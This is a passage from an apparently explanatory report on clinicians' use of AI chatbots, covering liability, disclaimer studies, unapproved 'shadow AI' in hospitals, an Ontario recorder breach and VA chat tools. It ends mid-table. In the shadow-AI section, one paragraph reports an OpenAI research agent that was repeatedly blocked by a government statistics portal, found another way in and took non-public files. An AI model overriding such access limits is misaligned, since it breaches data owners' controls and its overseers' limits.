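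| Reports of harm | The company must pass them to the regulator | No such duty unless the product is a device |

A drug's approved use gives doctors safety information that helps them prescribe it off-label. A doctor who prescribes prazosin for nightmares knows from its use for high blood pressure what doses people tolerate and that the first dose can make them faint. A chatbot has no approved medical use that could provide such knowledge, and the tests its developer runs before release are only a partial substitute.

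Incident reporting is imperfect even for AI products that regulators have reviewed. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) points out that the forms for device incidents have no fields for risks specific to AI. A doctor may not know where to report a problem with a chatbot that device law doesn't cover.

The analogy fits some AI products better than others. People use the phrase "off-label" for at least three situations:

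- **A general-purpose model used for medicine.** "Unlabelled" would be more accurate, since the model has no medical label to depart from.
- **An authorised AI device used beyond its authorisation.** This is the closest match to an off-label drug. Suppose a hospital ran Queen of Hearts, the heart-attack detector, on healthy people at routine check-ups. The device would still have instructions, a locked model and a maker with reporting duties, but nearly every alarm would be false because hardly anyone in that group is having a heart attack.
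- **A clinical AI tool used for patients or questions nobody tested it on.** A doctor might ask OpenEvidence for a drug dose for a premature baby, for instance. She may trust the answer more than she would trust ChatGPT's because the product is made for doctors, even if nobody has tested it on such questions.

A chatbot can also recommend that a patient take a drug off-label, which is a separate issue because it is the drug that is being put to an unapproved use. Lopez-Martinez tested this with Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, using 14,300 artificial questions about 35 drugs with well-known off-label uses. An automated check found off-label recommendations in 15.4% of the answers. Such recommendations can be medically sound. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models often suggested aripiprazole or risperidone to clinicians asking about obsessive-compulsive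 disorder, although the FDA has approved neither drug for that condition. But 291 of the 293 answers that mentioned these drugs suggested them only as an addition to another treatment or for patients who had responded only partly to treatment.

### How users learn a tool's limits

Flathers and colleagues note that developers restrict medical advice in their usage policies and remind users not to rely on chatbots for medical decisions. These terms are a poor substitute for a drug label. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI's usage policies barred people from using its services to give tailored medical advice without a licensed professional's involvement. That rule hardly restricts a doctor, who is a licensed professional, and it does not identify the medical tasks the model does badly. System cards contain more test results, but these mostly measure general ability.

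Users are more likely to see a warning in a model's answer than one placed elsewhere. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) measured how often models gave such warnings. The researchers collected 500 questions that patients commonly search for online, 100 each on symptoms and treatment, emergencies, drug safety, mental health and test results. They put each question three times to 17 language models released between 2022 and 2025. They also asked models that can read images to interpret 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin.

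An answer counted as having a disclaimer only if the model stated its own limits, for instance by saying that it was not qualified to give medical advice. "Consult your doctor" did not count. By this definition, disclaimers almost disappeared from the text answers:

| Year of the model's release | Text answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

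These data show the trend, but its starting point is weak because the 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. That model gave disclaimers in 80.7% of its mental health answers and only 0.3% of its answers about drug safety. The researchers ran all the tests in early 2025 through the developers' programming interfaces, so the figures may not match what people saw in the apps.

For images, Sharma and colleagues report that the disclaimer rate fell from 19.6% for 2023 models to 1.05% for 2025 models. The second number does not fit their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four 2025 models, gave disclaimers for 68.8% of chest X-rays and more than a quarter of the other images. A simple average of the four models is about 10%, which would be a much smaller decline.

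A newer study by Flathers and colleagues covers only mental health. They wrote 19 case descriptions, each in the voice of a clinician, a relative and a patient, and asked 41 models for recommendations. Of the 35,055 answers, 11% included a statement that the model was not a doctor or not qualified to advise. The share was 14% for cases in a patient's or relative's voice and 6% for those in a clinician's. Twenty-one models included the statement in fewer than 2% of answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus included it in 91%.

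The newer study found no clear pattern in disclaimers across model generations. Grok 3 gave none in the 2025 study, but the later Grok 4.3 gave them in more than half of its answers to patients in the newer study. Among Google's models, the rate fell from 62% of answers to patients for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 1% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The two studies used different questions, so their overall percentages do not form a single trend.

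Models still caution users in another way, by advising them to see a professional. In the newer study, about 85% of answers did this, as did 95% of answers to patients and relatives. The 85% may be somewhat high, since human readers of a sample found such advice less often than the software that classified the answers. For the man with pressure in his chest, "call an ambulance now" is much more useful than "I am not a doctor". Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer in every medical answer, but people may stop reading a sentence that appears every time. Neither study tested whether disclaimers change what people do.

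General warnings are even less useful to doctors, who aren't helped by advice to consult a doctor. The warnings may not help the developer much with regulators either. FDA's 2026 discussion paper on generative AI acknowledges that an answer telling the user what to do is no less directive when "talk to your doctor" is added, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce agrees.

### When a model changes without notice

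Doctors often learn how far to trust a tool by using it. Suppose a doctor asks a chatbot 150 questions about drug doses, checks every answer and finds no errors. If the chatbot's true error rate were 2%, the chance of it answering all 150 correctly would be 0.98^150, or about 5%, so she can be fairly confident that the rate is below 2% for questions like hers.

If the developer then replaces the model, her calculation applies only to the old one. The new model may be better on average but worse at dosing for patients with kidney failure. She would have to know that she needed to repeat her check, which would take 75 working days at two questions per day, roughly the average for OpenEvidence users.

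Developers do not always make it easy to notice when a model or app changes. Of the 41 models that Flathers and colleagues tested, only five came with a dated version that the researchers could keep using. They accessed the others through names that in some cases let the developer update the model without notice. An app can also change while its model stays the same, for example if the developer rewrites the app's hidden instructions or alters how it searches the web. Flathers and colleagues cite research in which a model's recommendations for depression shifted even though neither the model nor the prompt had changed.

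Some regulated products avoid this problem by locking the model, as Powerful Medical does. According to MedTech Dive, the device-makers' lobby MDMA told the FDA that locked models may need no monitoring after sale, while models that update themselves might. Locking means that a doctor's earlier experience with the model still applies, but the model can become less accurate if the patients, equipment or treatment guidelines change. Under a policy adopted in June 2026, the American Medical Association wants AI-driven clinical review tools audited every year and whenever the model, its training data or the clinical guidelines change significantly, Physicians Practice (2026) reports.

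### Who is responsible for a wrong answer

Suppose a doctor describes a 58-year-old man's symptoms to a chatbot, which suggests heartburn. She sends him home without an ECG, and he dies of a heart attack. His family could sue the doctor, the hospital or the chatbot's developer.

In a US malpractice case against the doctor, the family would have to show that her care fell below the standard of care and that this caused his death. The standard of care is what a reasonably competent doctor in the same field would have done. Such a doctor would almost certainly have ordered an ECG, so the chatbot's advice would be a poor defence. The same test gives different results in other situations:

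| Chatbot's advice | If the doctor follows it | If the doctor rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the standard of care | Usually not negligent, even if the patient does badly | Negligent if her departure from standard care causes harm |
| Departs from the standard of care | Negligent if this causes harm | Usually not negligent, even if the chatbot was right |

This is simplified, because competent doctors often disagree and the standard of care may allow several treatments. But it shows that a doctor takes little legal risk if she uses AI to confirm what she would have done anyway, and more if she follows unusual advice, even if that advice would have helped most patients.

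Doctors' representatives consider the liability doctors face for AI errors unfair. Medical Economics' *Are physicians responsible for AI errors?* (2025) describes a study that called physicians' position "no-win" because they are accountable for AI-assisted decisions they may not fully understand. Law360 quotes Jesse Ehrenfeld, then president of the American Medical Association, complaining in 2024 that if an algorithm led to discrimination against a patient, "you, solely the clinician, are liable". He was discussing a federal anti-discrimination rule, not malpractice law in general. The complaint is stronger for software a hospital requires its doctors to use than for a chatbot a doctor opens on her own phone.

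A hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence, although many American doctors are independent contractors. It can also be at fault itself, for example if managers did nothing despite knowing that nurses were ranking emergency patients with a chatbot bought for writing letters. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected its argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The ruling concerned a small sum and does not bind courts in medical cases, but a hospital could expect a similar ruling if its website chatbot misinformed a patient.

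The claim against the developer is the least predictable. The family could argue under product liability law that the chatbot had a defective design or inadequate warnings, or under consumer law that the company's advertising was misleading. The developer would reply that its terms warned against relying on the chatbot for medical purposes and that the doctor made the decision. It cannot make the second argument when a person consults a chatbot alone. Sermo's *Who is responsible when AI makes a medical mistake?* cites *Raine v. OpenAI*, in which Adam Raine's family alleges that ChatGPT contributed to his death. No physician was involved, so the case centres on the product.

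Courts also have to decide whether a chatbot's answer is part of a product or just information, since product liability law has traditionally not covered bad information. In *Krone* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice was injured, but the court held that wrong health advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A US federal court took a different approach in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother's lawsuit over a companion chatbot after her son's suicide. It let product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design and not the ideas it expressed. The parties later settled, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

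European law is about to become more favourable to claimants. The revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Manufacturers can also be liable under it for defects introduced by their own updates, which is relevant to unannounced changes to models. Courts will still have to decide whether a wrong answer is a defect in the software or mere information, as in *Krone*.

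A developer that avoids device review also gives up a possible defence. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review, blocks many state-law claims about a device's safety. A company that says its chatbot is not a device cannot use this defence.

### The provider groups' call

FDA accepted comments on its discussion paper until October 19, 2026. It received more than 500, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing health care providers asked FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of devices that use generative AI. They argued that the makers are best equipped to evaluate these tools.

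These groups represent people and organisations that could otherwise be sued, so they have an interest in this outcome. Their argument is still good for faults in the model, because a developer can test a model on thousands of cases and knows when it changes, while a doctor sees only her own patients. The argument is less convincing for errors that arise in use. If a doctor forgets to mention that the man's pain spreads to his left arm, the developer has no way of knowing.

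Granting the request would not settle who pays when a patient is harmed. The FDA can require a device maker to test and monitor its product, but state courts decide most malpractice claims. The request also covers only medical devices, so it leaves out most general-purpose chatbots.

"Developer" can mean either the company that makes a general-purpose model or the company that builds a medical device on it. In its paper, FDA suggests that the model maker could file information about the model with the agency. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), the device maker would still have to show independently that its device is safe and effective. The device maker would therefore answer to FDA for a model it did not build.

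Industry comments to FDA focus more on the people who use the product. The Chamber of Commerce wants FDA to consider whether a qualified person reviews an answer before anyone acts on it. It also asks the agency not to assume that products for patients are riskier. Counting a doctor's review as a safeguard is reasonable if the doctor has the time and information to catch mistakes, but otherwise the review mainly makes it easier to blame the doctor for them.

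The American Medical Association's position is more balanced than the October headline suggests. In 2025 the association told the federal government that liability for AI should be "appropriately apportioned", with limits on physicians' liability for AI errors. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) describes a later brief in which the association gives physicians, developers and health care organisations separate responsibilities. Under this division, the developer in the chest-pain case could be responsible for a model that often misses heart attacks, the hospital for letting staff use it untested and the doctor for skipping the ECG.

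### Could it become negligent not to use AI?

The standard of care changes as medicine does, so a doctor might one day be negligent for ignoring a tool that would have saved her patient. Courts have occasionally required precautions that were not yet customary. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for losses in a storm because their boats had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although most of the industry did not supply radios. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), Washington State's Supreme Court found eye doctors negligent for not giving a young woman a simple glaucoma test, even though the profession did not routinely test people under 40. Such rulings are rare in medicine, where courts usually defer to what competent doctors do.

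In both cases the neglected precaution was inexpensive, available and known to work. A general-purpose chatbot meets the first two conditions but rarely the third, since nobody has measured its performance on most medical tasks. Widespread use would not be enough to make consulting one a duty, because doctors who look up drug facts with AI may not agree that a careful doctor must consult it about chest pain. A narrow, reviewed tool is more likely to become a required precaution. If randomised trials showed that Queen of Hearts reduced deaths and guidelines recommended it, a hospital would need to justify refusing to use it.

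The argument for using AI is strongest where patients have few alternatives. *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026) reports that ATA Action, a telehealth lobby group, wants the FDA to compare AI with the care a patient would realistically get without it. In some rural areas, the alternative is a wait of months or no care at all. The group also wants manufacturers held accountable. Its comparison is a sensible way to judge whether a tool does more good than harm, but it still requires someone to measure how often the tool is wrong.

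A doctor who consults a chatbot may create evidence against herself. If the chatbot correctly suggests a heart attack and she dismisses the idea without ordering an ECG, the saved conversation could show a court that she had considered the right diagnosis and failed to check it.

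## Unassessed AI tools inside organisations

Hospitals mostly control new software when they buy it. A purchasing team signs the contract, security staff examine how the product stores data and who can log in, and a privacy officer checks what the supplier may do with patient information. In the United States, a company that handles this information for a hospital generally has to sign a business associate agreement, a contract that binds it to federal health privacy rules. If the software could affect care, clinicians should also test it on the tasks they want it for. Some AI tools reach staff without any of these checks, and others pass the privacy and security checks without anyone testing them on clinical tasks.

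### Five routes past the usual checks

The simplest way for an unassessed AI tool to enter an organisation is through an employee's personal account. When a nurse opens ChatGPT on her own phone, the hospital buys nothing, so its purchasing team has no reason to review the tool. The hospital also has no contract with the developer covering what she types in.

Browser extensions are small programs that add functions to a web browser. An extension that summarises or rewrites text may need permission to read whatever page is open, including a patient's record if the hospital's record system runs in the browser. Unless the hospital restricts extensions, staff can add one in a few clicks, without the review that ordinary software gets before installation.

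An AI meeting recorder joins a video call as if it were a participant, then writes a transcript and summary. It needs only the meeting link, which it can take from one person's calendar, so one participant's choice to use it can expose what everyone else says.

Suppliers sometimes add AI to software that an organisation already uses. A hospital may have reviewed its office software years before an update added a chatbot, and the old contract often still covers the product. An update can also change a chatbot that has already been approved. Microsoft's Copilot Chat could not search the web when inspectors examined its use in the US veterans' health system, but the health system later reported that web search was on.

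AI agents are programs that use a model to carry out a series of steps, such as opening a record and booking an appointment, without a person directing each one. An agent that uses a doctor's login has all her permissions, and the hospital's access controls treat its actions as hers.

| Route | Check it avoids | Would blocking chatbot websites at the hospital stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Personal account | Purchasing, privacy contract and security review | Only on the hospital's own network |
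| Browser extension | Review before software installation | Not reliably, since the extension may use other web addresses |
| Meeting recorder | Control over who attends and who keeps a record | No, if it joins from outside |
| AI feature in licensed software | Review of the new function, because the purchase came earlier | No |
| Agent with a staff login | Separate approval of what the agent may do | No |

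### Two surveys by companies with products to sell

Wolters Kluwer, which sells the medical reference UpToDate and an AI version of it, paid for a survey of US health workers in December 2025. CITE Research ran it online, according to a Wolters Kluwer press release (2026). The 518 respondents were 256 providers (people who care for patients) and 262 administrators. Wolters Kluwer's *Shadow AI* reports that 17% had used an unauthorised AI tool and another 40% had encountered one at work but not used it. The company adds these to get 57%, which readers could mistake for the share of staff who use such tools.

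The 17% may well be too low, because it counts only people who knew a rule existed and admitted to breaking it. One in five providers did not agree that their organisation communicated its AI policies clearly, compared with about one in ten administrators. Wolters Kluwer cites another survey, in which 58% of frontline health staff had used free, generic AI tools for work in the previous month. That figure may be too high as a measure of shadow AI, because some employers allow these tools.

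Almost half of those who had used unauthorised tools wanted to work faster, and a third said that approved tools were missing or lacked the functions they needed. Wolters Kluwer's *Shadow AI* (2026) reports that 26% of providers who used such tools did so out of curiosity or to experiment, compared with 10% of administrators, and suggests that providers may have a higher tolerance for risk. But the rates of unauthorised use in the two groups were 15% and 19%, so the survey found at most 49 such providers, and 26% of them is about a dozen people. The survey gives slightly better evidence that shadow AI is not mainly a habit of the young, since only 14% of providers with less than five years' experience had used an unauthorised tool.

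Imprivata, which sells software for managing logins and access, published a survey in September 2026 for which the research firm Vanson Bourne questioned 250 US healthcare leaders responsible for identity security, AI strategy or both. According to *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors* (Brinsa, 2026), 72% of these leaders said that staff deploy AI tools or agents without formal IT approval at least occasionally. The figure is a share of leaders, although the headline of TechTarget's *Shadow AI prevalent, as 72% of health orgs deploy without IT approval* (2026) makes it sound like a count of hospitals that break the rules. It also does not distinguish a hospital where this happened twice in a year from one where it happened every week.

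Brinsa, who writes for a consultancy, also notes that Imprivata does not explain how it recruited its respondents or how many people declined, and that its report ends with a product pitch. The survey is still useful because it covers how agents log in, which staff surveys rarely do. In clinical work, 35% of the organisations run agents under identities that clinicians delegate to them, 46% combine this with service accounts, which belong to software rather than a person, and 16% use service accounts alone. When an agent uses a clinician's identity, it is harder to establish afterwards which of them changed a record.

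According to Brinsa, 86% of the leaders nonetheless felt fairly sure that they could fully control what their agents do. They seem to have had little basis for that confidence where nobody had told them about the agents.

Putting someone in charge of AI does not seem to prevent unapproved deployment. It was more common where a chief AI officer oversaw AI strategy (73%) than where a chief information officer (54%) or a chief information security officer (44%) did. This does not show that chief AI officers make matters worse, because organisations that use more AI are probably more likely to appoint one, and an officer who looks for unapproved tools will find more of them.

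AI agents can do more damage than chatbots because they can take actions as well as answer questions. Brinsa describes an OpenAI research agent that was studying Australian spending on medicines in June 2026. When a government statistics portal repeatedly blocked its requests, the agent found another way in and retrieved files that were not public. Officials said that no personal data appeared to have been taken. Unlike that agent, which came from outside, a hospital agent with a doctor's login may not be blocked at all.

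### Interviews in European hospitals

A European investigation published on 24 November 2026 found doctors entering patient information into ChatGPT and Gemini without their hospitals' formal approval. Júlia Keserű, an independent researcher, led the work with the civil liberties network Liberties. Simon and Day's *Safe AI For Patients*, an announcement from the start of the project, lists partner groups in nine EU countries and describes plans to combine interviews with freedom of information requests to hospitals and public authorities.

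The news site EUobserver reported the findings, and *歐盟法規重疊難遵從 歐洲醫師私用ChatGPT引發病患隱私隱憂* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, summarises its article. The team interviewed more than 50 hospital employees, academics and patient advocates. Overworked doctors were using chatbots for diagnosis and record-keeping, and some of the information they typed in still identified the patient. Interviews like these can show that doctors use chatbots this way and why, but not how many do.

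Keserű partly blames European regulation. Hospital managers find the rules on data and AI so numerous and contradictory that they struggle to comply, while European start-ups with EU funding cannot easily get their products into public hospitals. Doctors who need help then turn to whatever AI tools are on their phones. Overlapping rules may well slow the approved alternatives, but they cannot be the whole cause. The Swedish doctors who described using ChatGPT through personal accounts did so before the AI Act became law, and American health workers do the same under different rules. Lack of time is a reason in all three places. Keserű also warns against simplifying the rules in ways that weaken patients' rights.

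### Evidence from other industries

Unassessed AI use also happens in workplaces other than hospitals. A 2025 University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries found that almost half of employees who used AI at work had used it in ways that broke their employer's policies. Some had put sensitive company information into public chatbots.

Data on leaks come mainly from IBM's annual study of data breaches, which the company uses to promote its security business. In the 2025 edition, 20% of organisations across all industries had suffered a breach involving unapproved ("shadow") AI, compared with 13% for approved AI. This difference does not show that unapproved tools are riskier per user, because the study did not compare how much people used each kind. High levels of shadow AI added about $200,000 to the average cost of a breach.

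In the same IBM study, 97% of the organisations that had a security incident involving their AI models or applications lacked proper access controls for AI. Judging whether those controls prevent incidents would also require knowing how many organisations without an incident lacked them. The study's $7.42 million figure is the average cost across healthcare breaches of every kind, although Wolters Kluwer presents it as the average cost of "AI security breaches" in healthcare.

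TechTarget's *Healthcare embraces AI while facing an identity security gap* describes a survey in which 27% of healthcare respondents were confident of recovering fully if an AI agent exposed an administrator's login details. Leaders in banking, education, government and telecoms reported a similar gap between the risks they recognised and their readiness for them.

### The recorder that joined hospital rounds in Ontario

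On 23 September 2024, doctors at an Ontario hospital met by video for hepatology rounds, a regular discussion of patients with liver disease. An AI recorder called Otter.ai joined the call without notice and transcribed it. This account comes from the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's letter *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025), which is based on what the hospital reported.

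The recorder belonged to a doctor who had left the hospital in June 2023. Against hospital policy, he had received the meeting invitations at his personal email address, and the organiser never took him off the list. When he installed Otter.ai on his own device in September 2024, it found the link in his personal calendar. Scassa notes in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach* that the tool joined the rounds even though he had stopped attending when he left.

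The hospital found out because Otter.ai emailed a summary and a link to the transcript after the meeting. The invitation list had 65 people. The transcript covered seven patients and included their names, diagnoses and treatment. The hospital told its staff to delete the email, and 53 people confirmed that they had deleted it or never received it. The other 12 seemed to have left the hospital. On 17 December, 12 weeks after the meeting, the hospital reported the breach to the privacy commissioner and wrote to the five patients who were still alive.

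The hospital told its former doctor to ask Otter.ai to delete its copy, but he did not reply, and nobody confirmed the deletion. The commissioner's office said that the hospital should have asked the company directly, since the hospital was responsible for the patients' information.

After the breach, the hospital blocked Otter.ai and similar tools on its network, banned unapproved AI tools for hospital work and updated its privacy training, which had not covered AI when the doctor took it in 2021 and 2022. The block would probably not have prevented the breach, because the recorder reached the meeting through a private account on a device outside the hospital. Two of the commissioner's recommendations address that route more directly. They are to audit whether people lose all their access as soon as they leave, including calendar invitations, and to require hosts to admit each participant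 from a virtual lobby whenever a meeting will cover patients' health information.

The hospital learned of the recording from an email the recorder sent. If the recorder had sent the transcript only to its owner, the hospital might never have found out.

### Approved chat tools in the veterans' health system

Unlike staff at the Ontario hospital, staff at the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals and clinics for former members of the US armed forces, were using chatbots that their employer had provided. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) offers two general-purpose chat tools that staff may use with patient information: VA GPT, which it built itself, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. The VA Office of Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, examined both in its *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), published on 11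 June.

The department had no way to measure how much clinicians used the tools for patient care. The inspectors found indirect signs of wide interest, including an internal discussion site about VA GPT with 10,997 active users over 90 days, though not all of them were necessarily clinicians. They also looked at an app, created by two employees, in which staff shared prompts, the instructions that people give a chatbot. Of its 135 prompts, 79 were clinical:

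- 56 for writing clinical notes;
- 17 for summarising information about patients;
- 6 for other purposes.

Of the 135 shared prompts, 79 (59%) were clinical, but staff chose which prompts to share, so the clinical share of all use may differ. The collection shows what clinicians wanted the tools for and that they were sharing prompts nobody had tested centrally. The department offered training and tips on writing prompts but did not review the prompts or their outputs. One of its AI leaders told the inspectors that the tools were "not purpose-built as clinical solutions".

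Leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and said users were responsible for how they used them. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while these tools write new text, such as an entry for a patient's record based on a transcript of the visit. The next doctor to read that entry might not be able to tell an invented allergy from a real one.

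The department was much stricter with Ambient AI Scribe, a product it was piloting that did similar work, listening to a consultation and drafting the note. It classed the scribe as "high-impact" under rules from the White House budget office, which apply when AI is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on health or safety. High-impact tools require testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, staff training, human oversight and other safeguards. The department did not class VA GPT or Copilot Chat as high-impact, so it did not have to apply these safeguards to them.

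| | Ambient AI Scribe | VA GPT and Copilot Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Drafting notes from consultations | General office work |
| Clinical use the inspectors found | Drafting notes | Mostly drafting notes and summaries |
| High-impact class | Yes | No |
| Required testing before clinical use | Yes | No |

The department seems to have treated the products differently because it classified each by its stated purpose, much as device law does. A draft is arguably not the principal basis for a decision if a clinician corrects it first, but this does not explain the difference, because clinicians correct the scribe's drafts too.

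Leaders also had a policy reason, because the White House memorandum that created the high-impact class told agencies to remove bureaucratic obstacles to AI. One leader said the aim was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level", which in practice meant individual clinicians. They could check a note against their memory of the visit but could not see whether colleagues elsewhere were finding the same error.

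AI leaders did not consult the National Center for Patient Safety, the health system's safety office, when they introduced the tools for clinical use. The center's AI lead recalled only one meeting about AI with the office that runs digital health. The inspectors searched the health system's incident reports, which number about 180,000 a year, and found no mention of AI. This is weak evidence that the tools are safe, because the reporting form had no category for AI and notes written with AI were not labelled.

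The inspectors did not identify any patient whom the tools had harmed. They made three recommendations to the head of the health system:

- define which clinical uses of the chat tools are permissible, who oversees them and how to reduce the risks;
- evaluate whether the scribe's safeguards should also apply to the chat tools;
- include AI in existing patient safety programmes and train staff to report problems.

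The health system agreed with the last two recommendations and agreed "in principle" with the one on permissible uses. It promised guidance that would require performance tests before clinical use, continued monitoring, task-specific training and penalties for misuse. Some work began earlier because the inspectors had issued a preliminary warning in January. The safety office gained a seat on an AI committee and planned to add AI to the incident form. Clinicians already have the tools, but the target date for all three recommendations is April 2027, 15 months after the warning.

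The VA Office of Inspector General used Copilot Chat itself to go through interview transcripts and documents for the review. Its team used standardised prompts that colleagues had reviewed, then compared the output with the original material. The clinicians' shared prompts had not been reviewed in this way.

### How courts expose invented citations

Lawyers also rely on general-purpose chatbots that nobody has assessed for legal work, but the resulting mistakes come to light more often. When a lawyer cites earlier court decisions to support an argument, the other side can look up each one in a database and has a strong motive to do so.

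In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a passenger sued an airline after a serving cart hit his knee. His lawyer used ChatGPT for research and cited court decisions that it had made up. The airline's lawyers told the judge they could not find the decisions, and the judge ordered the passenger's lawyers to provide copies. They filed texts that ChatGPT had also made up. The judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

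Fines have not stopped AI-invented material from reaching the courts. By late 2025 a public database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 cases worldwide that involved it. In one, a claim in London against Qatar National Bank, 18 of the 45 decisions cited did not exist. The client had done the research with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking.

Some of these cases began with shadow AI. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a prisoner's lawsuit because of invented citations. One of the lawyers had used ChatGPT without the approval the firm's policy required. In October 2025, two US federal judges also acknowledged that their own staff had used AI to help draft orders containing serious errors, in one case against the judge's policy. Lawyers in the cases had noticed the errors.

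Medicine has no equivalent of the opposing lawyer who reads a court filing looking for mistakes. The next doctor usually wants to trust the record and has little time to question it. Notes are also often hard to check quickly. A lawyer can look up whether a cited court decision exists, but the only evidence of what a patient said may be the note itself. Patients in many health systems can read their records and sometimes catch errors, but they may not know that a drug dose is wrong.

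The legal check on AI errors has limits. Opponents easily catch a citation to a decision that does not exist, but they take longer to spot a real decision that a chatbot has misdescribed. Contracts and private legal advice may never come before a judge, and a client who pastes a confidential letter into a chatbot leaves no false citation to find. The hundreds of known cases therefore show that the check works on invented decisions, but they are not a measure of how often lawyers' AI tools are wrong.

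### Bans and approved alternatives

Two American health systems have made opposite decisions about the AI tool OpenEvidence. Monument Health, in South Dakota and Wyoming, blocked it after finding that a doctor had entered information from more than 100 patient records, according to ICT&health's *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (2026). Its chief information officer then faced objections to the block. Sutter Health (2026), in California, announced in February that it would build the tool into its electronic record system so that doctors could search the medical literature while working on a patient's file.

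A ban takes effect within hours, while a proper assessment may take months, and a hospital that knows patient information is leaking has to act at once. A ban also gives staff a clear answer. The Ontario hospital now teaches staff that putting patient information into an unapproved tool is itself a privacy breach, for which they could personally be fined up to $200,000 Canadian.

Blocking chatbots on a hospital's network does not stop doctors from using them on their own phones. Samsung barred staff from using generative AI on company devices in 2023 after engineers pasted source code into ChatGPT, but such a rule still depends on staff not using their own devices instead. A doctor who uses her phone may retype the case from memory, which can introduce errors, and the hospital loses the network records that might have revealed the practice. Heavy penalties could also discourage her from reporting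 a mistake that the chatbot helped cause.

The usual alternative is to offer staff something better. Health and technology leaders on a panel convened by Wolters Kluwer (2026) in May agreed that shadow AI is a sign that an organisation has not met its users' needs, and that managers should treat it as feedback instead of misconduct. Wolters Kluwer sells approved tools, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. But the conclusion also fits the reasons that users give, since a good product could provide both speed and the missing functions. IAPP's *Ontario's IPC covers potential risks, guardrails as AI meets health care* describes a survey in which about a third of physicians wanted help finding and vetting AI products.

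Approved tools do not necessarily replace unapproved ones. In the Royal College of General Practitioners' survey of British GPs, 17% had an AI tool from their practice, and about a quarter of those also used one they had found themselves, compared with about 13% of the remaining GPs. This suggests that an approved tool has to be good at the particular jobs doctors now use unapproved ones for. It does not show that providing a tool encourages shadow AI, because doctors who are keen on AI may use more of both kinds. A hospital could test whether it does by measuring unapproved use before and after introducing a tool, which neither the Wolters Kluwer nor the Imprivata survey did.

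Approval has to cover tasks as well as products. The veterans' health system had already done what opponents of bans recommend, by giving staff chat tools for use with patient information. This dealt with much of the privacy problem, but without checking the accuracy of the notes. A hospital could instead approve one task at a time, as a quality improvement committee might, and test the chatbot on old cases before allowing it to summarise records.

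Monument Health might be able to solve its problem with a narrower rule than a complete block. Doctors can ask many treatment questions without identifying a patient, such as which blood thinner is safest in severe kidney disease. A rule that allowed such questions but barred patient details would be harder to enforce, but it would give doctors less reason to use their phones instead. It would protect patients' privacy, though the hospital would still need to find out whether the answers were good.

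## What is known about accuracy and harm

Most studies of medical AI test whether a model can answer a question correctly. Far fewer test whether a doctor or patient makes a better decision after reading the answer, and only a handful follow patients to see how they fare. The results get weaker as studies move from testing answers to testing decisions to tracking patient outcomes.

### Exam questions and written cases

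Recent models correctly answer almost every question on medical licensing exams. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got 97.4% right in a test at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. But an exam question supplies all the facts needed to answer it and has one correct answer. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 519 evaluations published up to early 2024, of which only 5% used data from real patient care.

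Models also do well on real cases that doctors have written up. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a blinded comparison in which an OpenAI model diagnosed emergency patients more accurately than senior doctors at every stage. However, the model was not significantly better than the doctors at including the dangerous diagnoses that must not be missed. The doctors who wrote the notes had also done part of the work by deciding which details mattered. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* reports that researchers at the Boston hospital group tested 21 models and found them still weak at listing possible diagnoses when information was missing.

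In a February 2025 audit of five public chatbots, about half of the answers to questions on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance were inaccurate or incomplete, CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports. The figure may not apply to ordinary questions, because the researchers based some of theirs on tropes that circulate online. Developers have also released newer models since the audit.

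### Two comparisons with opposite results

In June 2026, two research groups compared general-purpose models with clinical AI tools. Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone found that the general-purpose models were better. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenEvidence, a clinical tool, was better.

Both groups used real questions from doctors, as well as HealthBench, the collection of health conversations that OpenAI developed to test its models.

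| | NYU Langone | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
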